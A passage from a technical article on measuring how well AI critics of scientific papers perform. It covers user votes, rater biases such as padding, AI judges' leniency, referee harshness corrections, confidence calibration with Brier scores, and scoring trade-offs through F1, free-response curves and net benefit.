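Users never gave their reasons, so the table records Gemini's guesses. One of the researchers' checks compared 26 of these guesses with the papers and found 23 correct. The three mistakes all concerned whether a correct complaint was trivial or substantial, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the 22.3% as an upper limit. Gemini was also given only the part of the paper that the critic had received, so it could not detect that a complaint was false if the answer lay in a part that the system had cut off.

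One paper accounted for 41 of the 283 votes against. Without that paper, the share of false complaints falls to 33.9%, though they remain the largest group. There is so little data that one user could move the figure by almost five percentage points.

The larger difficulty is that users voted on only 2.5% of the complaints. If all the complaints they ignored were valid, only 0.4% of all complaints were false. If the complaints they voted on were typical, the figure would be at least 16% (109 of 690). This is a minimum because nobody checked whether the complaints with favourable votes were right. People may vote mainly when a complaint delights or irritates them, and skip those that would take an hour to check.

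The button for marking complaints as resolved doesn't help much. Users pressed it for 41% of the complaints they had voted against, compared with 24% of those they had voted for. Many users probably pressed it to dismiss a complaint rather than to report a fix.

Votes therefore can't establish a critic's precision, but they can reveal problems that a laboratory test might miss. For example, a tester who gives the critic a clean text file would never see the 18 complaints caused by faulty file conversion. Votes could also help a developer compare two versions of a critic if the site assigned users to the versions at random, since voters' habits would then affect both versions equally.

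### Who can be trusted to judge?

*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups as judges of reviews at the 2022 NeurIPS conference: authors, who know their papers best, and other researchers in the field, who have less at stake. Authors, referees and the senior researchers who supervise referees gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. Each rating scored a whole review on a seven-point scale, rather than a single complaint.

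For one experiment, the team lengthened ten reviews without adding anything useful. They turned the headings of the review form into sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed 458 researchers, who knew the field but had not seen the reviews, either the original or the padded version.

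The padded reviews scored higher, averaging 4.29 compared with 3.73 for the originals, according to slides by Nihar Shah, one of the researchers, in the collection by Khuong and colleagues. When a random rating of the padded version of a review is compared with a random rating of the original, the padded version scores higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded version covered nothing new.

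This casts some doubt on older research that used such ratings to measure whether referees had improved. Padding raised the overall score by about 9% of the scale's range. In the 2004 *BMJ* trial, self-taught referees gained 0.29 points, or about 7% of its scale's range. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough, but training that only made referees write more might have produced a similar gain. The trial's counts of planted errors don't have this weakness. Ratings still have some value. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment with a fictitious medical paper, in which editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the paper's known flaws.

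Authors were also biased against reviews that recommended rejecting their paper. They rated these reviews 1.4 points lower, according to the preprint of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), which is two and a half times the effect of padding. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length of the reviews and the ratings other people gave them, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain all of it.

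Both biases matter for AI critics, which can produce fluent text of any length and be as polite as their developers like. Kim and colleagues mention surveys at AAAI in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. Participants could have preferred the AI reviews because they were better, longer or friendlier, and a survey alone can't show which. Shah objects to subjective ratings for this reason and recommends testing directly whether AI critics detect errors, although such tests measure only recall.

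Judging complaints one at a time should reduce the effect of length, because a long review then gets no credit for being long. It probably doesn't remove the effect. In Kim's study, each AI complaint came with quotations from the paper and a comment on each quotation, while a referee might make the same point in two sentences. Of GPT-5.2's complaints that reached the question about evidence, the scientists found the evidence sufficient for 97%, and some of that may reflect the format. A tester could check this by rewriting the complaints from both sources in the same form and length before anyone rates them, which would also help to hide their origin.

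Language models could rate complaints in place of scientists, and on a simple comparison they do well. Kim's team had Claude Opus 4.7 rate the 908 complaints that two scientists had rated. It agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. On significance and evidence, it agreed with the scientists two or three percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

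This encouraged the team to use an AI judge in the benchmark that they released in May 2026. The same three critics took part again, writing new reviews of 78 papers under nearly the same conditions. The share of complaints that were fully positive changed a great deal for two of them:

| Critic | Fully positive according to scientists | Fully positive according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
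| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The small change in the papers and the software is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2's score rose by 29 points and Gemini's by only 3. The AI judge was probably more lenient than the scientists, especially towards GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed complaints among the failures of AI judges, and a critic that writes in that style would benefit most. The high agreement rate did not reveal this leniency, because most complaints are correct and a lenient judge will agree with the scientists about all of those. GPT-5.4's precision of about 94% in the same benchmark also comes from an AI judge, so scientists might well have scored it much lower.

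A program or a model with the right document can be a good judge of complaints about arithmetic or the wording of a cited paper. The best available judge of other complaints is a specialist who did not write the paper or build the critic. A tester who can't afford to have specialists rate every complaint can have them rate a random sample from each critic, then use those ratings to correct the AI judge's figures for that critic. A single correction for all critics would have left Gemini's score too low and GPT-5.2's too high.

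### Why the figures range so widely

The results so far look contradictory when they stand side by side.

| Study | Critic | What counts as a good complaint | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Most critics tested | Not clearly false | Over 90% |
| Kim and colleagues, AI judge | GPT-5.2 | Correct, significant and well supported | 89% |
| Kim and colleagues, scientists | GPT-5.2 | Correct and clearly stated | 86% |
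| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | A real mistake | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues, scientists | GPT-5.2 | Correct, significant and well supported | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.6 | A vote in favour | 59% of votes |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | A real and potentially substantive mistake | 27% |

Much of the range in reported precision comes from how studies define it. Suppose a critic makes 100 complaints. Fifty are correct, important and well supported, 25 are correct but minor, 15 are too vague or debatable to settle, and 10 are clearly false. A study that counts only the clearly false complaints against the critic would report 90% precision. One that requires complaints to be correct and clear would report 75%, and one that also requires them to be important would report 50%.

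How often a critic is right also depends on the type of complaint it makes. Bianchi's checker looks for slips that are easy to verify, so most of its reports are true but few are important. Kim's critics had to choose the five most significant problems, which pushed them towards ambitious objections about methods and conclusions. Such objections matter more when they are right, but they also give the critic more chances to misunderstand the paper or the field's customs.

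The figures also come from different kinds of papers and different ways of selecting complaints. A critic can hardly avoid scoring poorly on papers with few flaws. The manuscripts in Kim's study were good enough for *Nature* journals to publish after revision, while Bianchi's team picked papers that already looked faulty. OpenAIReview's users chose which complaints to vote on. Its 59% is close to the 58% that the AI judge in Kim's benchmark gave the same tool with a slightly newer model, but the match is probably a coincidence, because there were so few votes and the standards were so different.

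Precision figures are much easier to compare when testers publish how many complaints were important, minor, undecided or false, and how many the critic made per paper. An author who wants every typo found can then count minor complaints along with important ones, and an editor can leave them out.

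## Checking severity and confidence

Besides listing complaints, referees usually score the paper, present some problems as reasons for rejection and others as suggestions, and often state how confident they are. Researchers call getting any of these right "calibration", but a referee can be good at one and bad at another. Someone who scores papers exactly as colleagues do may still treat a missing comparison as fatal. An AI critic may weigh flaws sensibly but claim to be 95% sure of complaints that are valid only 80% of the time.

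### Harsh and generous referees

In 2016, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) asked referees to rate each paper from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as novelty and clarity, and to reserve ratings of 3 or more for the top 30% of submissions. Nearly 60% of the ratings were 3 or higher, a sign of the significant miscalibration that *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports. Inflated ratings would do little harm if all referees were equally generous, because the order of the papers would stay the same. But when some referees are more generous than others, a paper can rank above a better one because it had a more generous referee.

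Suppose referee A scores papers X and Z, and referee B scores Y and Z, on a ten-point scale:

| | Paper X | Paper Y | Paper Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A | 7 | – | 8 |
| Referee B | – | 5 | 5 |

X has a higher score than Y, but B gave Z three points less than A did. The usual correction treats each score as a sum:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of paper *i*'s score that all referees share, *b*ⱼ is referee *j*'s offset (positive for a generous referee), and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that referee's individual opinion of that paper. If the gap on Z comes entirely from a difference in harshness, A's offset is +1.5 and B's is −1.5. Subtracting the offsets gives X a score of 5.5 and Y a score of 6.5, so Y moves ahead.

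But A may simply have liked Z more than B did. NeurIPS chairs have adjusted scores for harshness since at least 2005, and Cortes and Lawrence fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality, 1.27 for particular opinions and 0.24 for harshness, so harshness accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. With these variances, when two reviewers share a single paper, the best guess is that harshness explains about a sixth of the gap between their scores for it. In the example that is half a point, and correcting for it would leave X ahead.

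Referees' offsets can be estimated more accurately when they share more papers. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) also gives more weight to scores that referees are surer of. Each referee gives a score and an uncertainty σ, chosen so that they see a two-thirds chance of the right score being within σ of the one they gave. A program then finds the quality *v* of each paper and the offset *b* of each referee that minimise the sum of (*s* − *v* − *b*)² / σ² over all scores *s*. A score with an uncertainty of 5 points therefore counts nine times as much as one with an uncertainty of 15. The method requires a chain of shared papers linking all the referees. If one group reads only heart trials and another only brain scans, the scores can't be used to work out which group is harsher.

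In a simulation with 3,000 items, 15 assessors and a 100-point scale, plain averages of two scores were off by about 10 points. Correcting for the assessors' offsets reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, and also using their stated uncertainties reduced it by about one more point.

Conference chairs should expect less benefit than the simulation showed. Each simulated assessor scored at least 400 items, whereas NeurIPS referees in 2014 read at most five papers each. The simulated assessors' offsets varied as much as the items' true quality, while at NeurIPS the variance of the offsets was less than a fifth of the variance in true quality. The simulated assessors also always stated their uncertainty accurately.

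*Two cultures* (2020) describes a trial of the method with a real funding panel. The panel's 11 assessors scored 44 bids, and 13 won. The method would have replaced some of the winners, but without a true ranking, nobody can say whether the replacements would have been better.

### Scores that no offset can fix

An offset assumes that a harsh referee is equally harsh on every paper. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, doubt that real referees are so consistent. Referee A's 0.2 might mean the same as referee B's 0.1, while A's 0.3 means the same as B's 0.9, and adding a fixed number to B's scores can't make both pairs match. They quote John Langford, the 2012 programme chair of ICML, another machine-learning conference. His team tried normalising referees' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

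Many researchers therefore prefer to use only each referee's ranking of the papers they read. Asking for a ranking can also break ties, which are common. At NeurIPS in 2016, two papers rated by the same referee received identical ratings 40% of the time. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the papers are, and if each referee reads only one paper, it contains no information.

Wang and Shah proved that scores are still informative in that extreme case, even if the referees' scales are unknown. They assume only that each referee would give a better paper a higher score and that chance decides who reads which paper. Suppose a generous referee would give the better of two papers 1.0 and the worse one 0.6, while a strict referee would give them 0.4 and 0:

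| Who reads the better paper | Its score | The worse paper's score | Gap | Is the higher score right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous referee | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Strict referee | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | No |

Always choosing the paper with the higher score is right half the time. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. This holds for other numbers too, because whenever the two assignments point to different papers, the correct assignment has the larger gap.

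Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the gap *d*, such as ½(1 + *d* / (1 + *d*)). In the example, this probability is 75% for the large gap and 58% for the small one. The choice is right 75% of the time if the generous referee reads the better paper and 42% of the time if the strict one does, which makes it right 58% of the time overall.

No conference would want to accept papers by tossing a weighted coin, and when referees agree on the scale, the method does worse than choosing the paper with the higher score. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated referees, it made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. The proof matters mainly because it shows that converting scores into rankings discards information, even when the scales are arbitrary.

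AI critics differ in harshness too. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026) compares models' ratings with those of human referees. For ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B was 1.81 points more generous than the humans, and GPT-5.4 was 0.54 points harsher. An AI critic's offset is easier to estimate than a person's, because a tester can run the same critic on thousands of papers. But an offset measured at one conference may not hold at another. Llama was 1.50 points more generous than the humans for ICLR 2023 and 2.43 points more generous for NeurIPS 2022.

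### Real flaws with the wrong weight

Authors need to know which complaints could get their paper rejected, and a score doesn't show this. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) examined how AI critics handle this, using 48 papers on AI safety from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025, half of which had been accepted. Language models split the official reviews into 670 complaints and recorded how the area chair treated each one after the authors had replied. The area chairs treated 79 as decisive, meaning grounds for rejection. All 79 were about rejected papers, because Jin counts no complaint about an accepted paper as decisive.

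Between February and April 2026, Jin ran four AI critics on these papers in six combinations of critic and model, running each combination three times. The critics were a single prompt by Liang and others; OpenAIReview; the AI Scientist project's reviewer, which revises its own draft; and MARG, which divides the work among several cooperating agents. Language models also split the critics' reviews into complaints, and marked a complaint as decisive if the critic seemed to intend it as a reason to reject the paper. An AI complaint matched an official one if fixing one problem would also fix the other.

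The false decisive rate is the share of a critic's complaints about accepted papers that are wrongly marked as decisive:

false decisive rate = (decisive complaints − excused ones) / all complaints

The excused complaints identify a problem that the authors had resolved in the discussion but not yet fixed in the version the critic read. The fourth column of the table is the rate multiplied by the number of complaints per accepted paper. For rejected papers, the last column gives the share of the area chairs' decisive complaints that the critic also raised.

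| Critic and model | Complaints per accepted paper | False decisive rate | False decisive complaints per accepted paper | Rate among the three most severe complaints | Recall of decisive complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang prompt, Claude Opus | 11.1 | 49% | 5.4 | 91% | 68% |
| AI Scientist, Claude Opus | 11.7 | 36% | 4.2 | 90% | 65% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 7.5 | 37% | 2.8 | 70% | 22% |
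| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 5.3 | 25% | 1.3 | 38% | 26% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55% | 2.6 | 78% | 37% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 10.8 | 10% | 1.1 | 28% | 31% |

Five of the six combinations marked between 25% and 55% of their complaints about accepted papers as decisive. The Liang prompt with Claude Opus had the best recall of decisive complaints, but it marked 49% of its complaints as decisive on accepted papers and 52% on rejected ones. How often it marked complaints as decisive was therefore almost no help in telling rejected papers from accepted ones. On rejected papers, at most 36% of any critic's decisive complaints matched one that the area chair also found decisive.

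In one case, a referee noted that the authors had not formally validated an estimator, a moderate problem that they later resolved. Claude Opus, using the Liang prompt, presented the same issue as a fatal objection, claiming that the estimator does not approximate the quantity it is supposed to measure. The match counts toward the critic's recall, but an author who believed the complaint might abandon a sound method.

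Adding minor complaints to a review can lower the false decisive rate without removing any false decisive complaints. If three of a critic's six complaints are false decisive ones, the rate is 50%, but adding 24 remarks about typos lowers it to 10%. Jin therefore also calculates the rate for each review's three most severe complaints. On this measure, MARG's rate rises from 10% to 28%, so its less severe complaints explain part of its low overall rate, but it still has the lowest rate of the six compared.

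Counting false decisive complaints per paper also avoids dilution, and it can change how reviewers rank. The AI Scientist reviewer had a higher rate of these complaints with GPT-4o than with Claude Opus, but it made fewer of them per paper with GPT-4o because it wrote less than half as many complaints in total.

Jin treats every accepted paper as free of decisive flaws by definition, but acceptance decisions are noisy. Some accepted papers probably have flaws that another committee would have considered fatal, and a critic that finds one is scored as raising a false alarm. Jin reduced this problem by choosing papers with unambiguous decisions and clear reasons for them. Noise is also unlikely to explain why a critic marks complaints as decisive equally often in accepted and rejected papers, unless the decisions had almost nothing to do with the papers' flaws. If anything, the accepted papers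 should have looked better to the critics than to the referees, because the critics read the final versions.

Jin's method of identifying decisive complaints is probably a bigger weakness. Reviews written with the Liang prompt have a section for potential reasons for rejection, and the software treated complaints in that section as decisive. A critic that has to fill such a section will put something there for any paper, so the similar rates may partly reflect the form of the review. OpenAIReview doesn't label severity, so the software had to infer it from the wording. Jin describes the rates as approximate for these reasons. The sample is also small, and MARG's 10% is compatible with anything from 0% to 23%.

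A better test would have the critic label the severity of each complaint and have experts grade the same complaints without seeing its labels. Replacing the experts with a model is risky. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 908 complaints that two scientists had rated. Among the complaints it rightly accepted as valid, it misjudged the significance of 56 and the evidence for only 13. The scientists often disagreed with each other about significance, so testers should expect even a perfect critic to disagree with some of their grades.

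### How sure a critic is

Giving confident assessors more weight, as MacKay and colleagues do, helps only if confident assessors are right more often. Conferences routinely ask referees to rate their confidence. At NeurIPS in 2014, the scale ran from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty).

Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.39 between the two committees' confidence in the same papers, so a referee's confidence depends partly on the paper. Among accepted papers, confidence predicted later citations (a correlation of 0.25), while quality scores did not (0.05). They suspect that clear writing makes referees more confident and attracts citations.

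*Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) finds that low-confidence reviews focus on clarity and high-confidence ones on soundness. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) finds that more confident referees also give slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.115 between confidence and score across 14,359 ICLR 2023 reviews. None of these studies checks whether confident referees' complaints are valid more often, though the planted-error experiments could have tested this.

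To check an AI critic's confidence, a tester can have it attach a probability to each complaint before anyone judges whether the complaint is valid. The critic is well calibrated if about 80% of the complaints it marks 80% turn out to be valid, and likewise at other levels. The Brier score combines the results into one number:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of complaints, *p*ᵢ is the stated probability that complaint *i* is valid, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the complaint is valid and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is zero. A complaint marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is valid and 0.81 if it is false.

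Suppose four critics make the same 20 complaints but state different probabilities that the complaints are valid. Experts find that nine of the first ten complaints are valid and six of the other ten.

| Critic | Probability stated for the first ten | Probability stated for the other ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.165 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0.228 |
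| D | 99% | 85% | 0.200 |

B is well calibrated overall, since 15 of the 20 complaints are valid, but its probabilities don't help an author decide which complaints to take seriously. D is overconfident but rightly gives the first ten complaints higher probabilities. D's Brier score is worse than B's, but D is more useful because a tester who knows its record can read 99% as 90% and 85% as 60%, matching A's probabilities. Relabelling can't improve B in this way. Testers should therefore publish the share of valid complaints at each stated probability as well as the Brier score.

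The Brier score also depends on what share of complaints are valid. The scientists in Kim's study judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's complaints correct, so if it had given every complaint 86% confidence, its Brier score would have been about 0.12. Stated confidence is useful only if it scores better than that kind of constant guess. The test also needs many complaints, because out of 100 that each have an 80% chance of being valid, anywhere from 72 to 88 could easily be valid.

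The available evidence gives little reason to trust AI systems' stated confidence, though this evidence comes from related tasks. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested nine models on predictions about whole papers. Their stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 100%, no matter how wrong their predictions were. Even gpt-oss-120B, the most accurate of the models that reason before answering, was substantially overconfident, with stated confidence mostly between 80% and 95%. Giving models the full text instead of the abstract raised their confidence, but large errors remained.

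*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) calculated Brier scores for models that selected studies for literature reviews. Single models were poorly calibrated, and some of the worst calibrated had found nearly all the relevant studies. Adding a second model to criticise the first one's decisions improved the scores.

Two studies from May 2026 compare AI critics' confidence with that of human referees. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, most models were 0.3 to 0.8 points more confident than referees, and even models that rated papers harshly could be more confident. *PRAIB* found that every combination of model and prompt was, on average, more confident than the median referee. It calls this overconfidence, but higher confidence would be justified if a critic were right more often than referees.

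It is more worrying that Qwen's confidence changed with the prompt. On ICLR papers, its confidence exceeded the referees' by 1.12 points with concise instructions and by 0.50 points with longer ones, but the concise instructions probably didn't make its reviews more accurate.

None of this shows whether the complaints an AI critic is most sure of are also the most likely to be valid. Zubeldia and colleagues might have been able to test this, but their software removed low-confidence complaints before the judging. The judges rejected mathematical complaints far more often than general ones, so an author can already tell a good deal about a complaint's likely validity from its subject. A critic's stated confidence is useful only if it improves on that baseline.

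Researchers could find out by repeating Kim's experiment and asking each critic to attach a probability to every complaint. If the probabilities proved informative, users could set a minimum probability for the complaints they see.

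## Scoring the trade-off in one number or several

A user who sets a higher minimum probability for complaints gets fewer false complaints but also catches fewer real problems. To tell whether that is an improvement, a tester needs to weigh missed problems against false complaints. Several scores do this, and they can rank the same two critics differently.

Suppose two critics review ten papers that contain 100 real flaws in total. The cautious critic has the recall and precision that Bianchi and colleagues measured, in separate experiments, for their GPT-5 checker in 2025. The aggressive critic's recall and precision are invented.

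| | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 60 | 80 |
| False complaints | 12 | 80 |
| All complaints | 72 | 160 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 83.2% | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every valid complaint catches a different flaw and, for now, that all flaws matter equally.

### F1 and F-beta

The most common single score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

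F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*V* / (*N* + *M*)

Here *V* is the number of valid complaints, *N* the number of real flaws and *M* the total number of complaints. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a critic with almost no recall gets a low F1 even if its precision is perfect. The cautious critic has an F1 of 0.70 and the aggressive one 0.62.

F-beta is a more general version with an adjustable weight β. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) defines it in terms of probabilities, and with counts it becomes:

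F-beta = (1 + β²)*V* / (β²*N* + *M*)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and higher values put more weight on recall. With β = 2 (F2), the ranking reverses, and the aggressive critic scores 0.71 to the cautious critic's 0.64. They tie when β is about 1.4. The right β doesn't depend on the critics themselves, and a tester who reports F1 out of habit is still choosing to weight precision and recall equally.

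Few readers could say what β they want, but they might be able to say how many false complaints they would accept for one more catch. F1 doesn't correspond to a fixed number. A complaint with probability *p* of catching a new flaw adds, on average, 2*p* to the top of the fraction 2*V* / (*N* + *M*) and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises if *p* is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that for well-calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the system can reach.

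A critic whose best F1 is 0.70 should therefore make every complaint that has at least a 35% chance of being valid. That threshold suits a reader who thinks a valid complaint helps 1.9 times as much as a false one hurts. If the critic's best F1 is only 0.40, the threshold drops to 20%, which suits a reader who thinks a valid complaint helps four times as much as a false one hurts. Testers who rank critics by F1 thus apply a more lenient standard to weak critics, although a false complaint wastes just as much of the reader's time whichever critic makes it.

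The threshold also can't go above 50%, because F1 can't exceed 1. A critic tuned for F1 therefore won't suit a reader who loses more from a false complaint than they gain from a valid one.

Lipton and colleagues point out two stranger consequences. One is that whether the critic should make a complaint depends on what else it has found. If the critic's best complaint has a 10% chance of being valid, making it raises the expected F1. But if the critic also has many complaints with a 50% chance each, its best F1 is about 0.67, and it should leave out any complaint with less than a 33% chance. The reviewed paper's author would have no reason to value the 10% complaint differently in the two cases.

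A critic that can't tell its good complaints from its bad ones maximises its expected F1 by making every complaint it can think of. Suppose it has 1,000 possible complaints, 50 of which are valid and together catch all the flaws. If it picks 100 at random, its expected F1 is 0.07. If it makes all 1,000, its F1 is 0.10, and the reader gets 950 false complaints.

### Recall at a fixed number of false complaints

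Radiologists face the same problem with software that marks suspicious spots on scans. They often use a free-response ROC curve, which plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per scan. The software scores each mark, and the tester draws the curve by gradually lowering the score a mark needs to count. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016) describes the LUNA16 challenge for lung nodules, where the overall result was the average recall at seven points on this curve, from one false mark per eight scans to eight per scan.

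In the example, the cautious critic catches 60% of the flaws with 1.2 false complaints per paper, and the aggressive one catches 80% with 8. One pair of figures per critic doesn't show which is better at distinguishing real flaws from imaginary ones. To compare them, the tester could remove the aggressive critic's least confident complaints until it too makes only 1.2 false ones per paper. If it still catches 65% of the flaws, it is the better critic and was only set to complain too readily. If it catches only 45%, its higher recall came from making more complaints.

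This comparison requires a critic that ranks its complaints, or one that the tester can run several times with different instructions, and someone to judge which complaints are false. Measuring recall at a fixed number of complaints, such as the first five per paper, takes less work because the tester only has to check which known flaws the critic caught. But the limit caps recall on papers with many flaws.

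The right number of false complaints depends on how much trouble they cause. *Towards Single-phase Single-stage Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Chest CT Imaging* (2018) argues that radiologists can dismiss a false mark much more easily than they can find a nodule that the software missed. It therefore recommends averaging recall only at one, two and four false marks per scan. False complaints about papers probably take longer to dismiss, since the scientists who rated complaints for Kim and colleagues needed about seven minutes for each.

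Park (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems*, describes several weaknesses of these scores. The average score depends on which false-mark rates the tester includes, so scores from studies that use different rates aren't comparable. A single bad scan can also dominate the average number of false marks per scan. If the software makes 100 false marks on one scan and none on the other 99, the average is one per scan, the same as if it had made one on each.

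In Park's last example, software with a recall of 90% and a precision of 50% makes 1.8 false marks per scan if each scan has two nodules, but 9 if each has ten. A critic with constant precision would likewise make more false complaints about papers with more flaws. But if a critic makes the same number of false complaints about every paper, its precision changes with the number of flaws. A tester can tell which description fits a critic better by counting its false complaints on copies with few and with many planted errors.

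### Severity-weighted recall

So far a wrong sign in the main theorem has counted as much as a mislabelled axis. Severity-weighted recall gives each flaw a weight *w*:

weighted recall = total weight of the flaws caught / total weight of all flaws

Suppose 30 of the 100 flaws are important and 70 are minor. Bianchi and colleagues rated about a third of their checker's confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, so assume 20 of the cautious critic's 60 catches are important and 40 are minor. Suppose the aggressive critic catches 22 important flaws and 58 minor ones.

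| Weight of an important flaw | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary recall) | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 64% | 76% |
| Only important flaws count | 67% | 73% |

The aggressive critic's lead shrinks from 20 points to 7 because nearly all the additional problems it catches are minor. Weighted recall doesn't include false complaints, so the critic would keep that lead no matter how many it made.

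The weights are only as reliable as the severity grades, and experts often disagree about those, so a tester should check whether the ranking changes with a second expert's grades.

Testers can also weight flaws so that a few papers with many flaws don't dominate the result. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes a method that makes the weights of each patient's lesions add up to one, so that a patient with ten lesions counts as much as a patient with one. Doing the same for the flaws in each paper measures how well the critic serves the average author.

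### Net benefit

Net benefit puts an explicit price on each outcome. If a valid complaint is worth *b* and a false one costs *c*, then:

net benefit = *bV* − *cF*

where *F* is the number of false complaints. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose formula for judging predictions *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* quotes. He multiplied correct positive predictions by a profit and false ones by a loss, and divided the difference by the total number of cases. For critiques, one can divide by the number of papers instead, so nobody has to count the sound passages that the critic left alone.

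The cautious critic's net benefit is 60*b* − 12*c* and the aggressive one's is 80*b* − 80*c*. The aggressive critic catches 20 more flaws but makes 68 more false complaints, so it is better only if the benefit of catching a flaw is more than 3.4 times (68/20) the harm of a false complaint. The next table uses the harm of one false complaint as its unit.

| Value of a catch | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
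|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | −40 |
| 1 | 48 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 192 | 192 |
| 5 | 288 | 320 |
| 10 | 588 | 720 |

A critic that reports no flaws has a net benefit of zero. The aggressive critic is therefore worse than no critic when the value is below 1, even though it catches four out of five flaws and has a respectable F1 of 0.62.

Reading takes time even when a complaint is right, and some correct complaints aren't worth reading. A fuller version separates the important valid complaints *I* from the trivial ones *T*, and charges a checking cost *k* for each of the *M* complaints:

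net benefit = *bI* − *tT* − *cF* − *kM*

Here *t* is the harm from a trivial complaint and *c* is the harm from a false one, such as an unnecessary change to the paper. Neither includes the time spent checking, which *k* already covers. For an author who wants every typo found, *t* can be negative, because a trivial complaint is then a small gain.

These additional burdens can change the comparison a great deal. If all 100 flaws are worth catching but the burden of checking each complaint is half the harm from a false one, the aggressive critic's 88 additional complaints add a burden equal to the harm from 44 false complaints. The break-even value then rises from 3.4 to 5.6. If only the important flaws are worth catching, the aggressive critic has two more useful catches to set against its 68 additional false complaints, and the break-even value is 34 without the burden of checking and 56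 with it.

Nobody knows these weights. According to the paper that quotes Peirce, profit and loss are usually impossible to measure in medicine too, so medical researchers use a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of weights. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, covers a range in which missing a cancer is between 2.3 and 19 times as bad as sending a harmless sample for further tests.

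A curve doesn't help if people can't agree on a plausible range, a limitation that *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also notes. But people often don't need an exact value for a catch. An editor choosing between the two critics only needs to know whether a catch is worth more or less than 3.4 false complaints.

### When a critic should report a complaint

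The same prices determine which complaints a critic should make. A complaint with a probability *p* of being valid brings an expected gain of *pb* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*. It is worth making if the gain is larger:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If catching a real flaw does as much good as a false complaint does harm, the threshold for raising a complaint is 50%. If it does four times as much good, the threshold is 20%. Doctors use the same rule in reverse to find out how a patient weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. An editor could likewise be asked how likely a complaint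 must be to be correct before it is worth passing on to an author.

With a checking cost, the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a correct complaint adds 5 points to a critic's score, a false one subtracts 1, and checking either kind subtracts another 0.5. The critic should then raise a complaint only if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. Without the deduction for checking, the threshold would be 17%. If the deduction for checking were larger than the points for a correct complaint, even a complaint certain to be correct would lower the score, so the critic should say nothing.

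OpenAI's developers apply this reasoning to a code reviewer trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) want the reviewer's comments to maximise the probability of being correct times the cost saved, minus the cost of human verification, minus the probability of being incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. They add that a correct comment on style can do more harm than good, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

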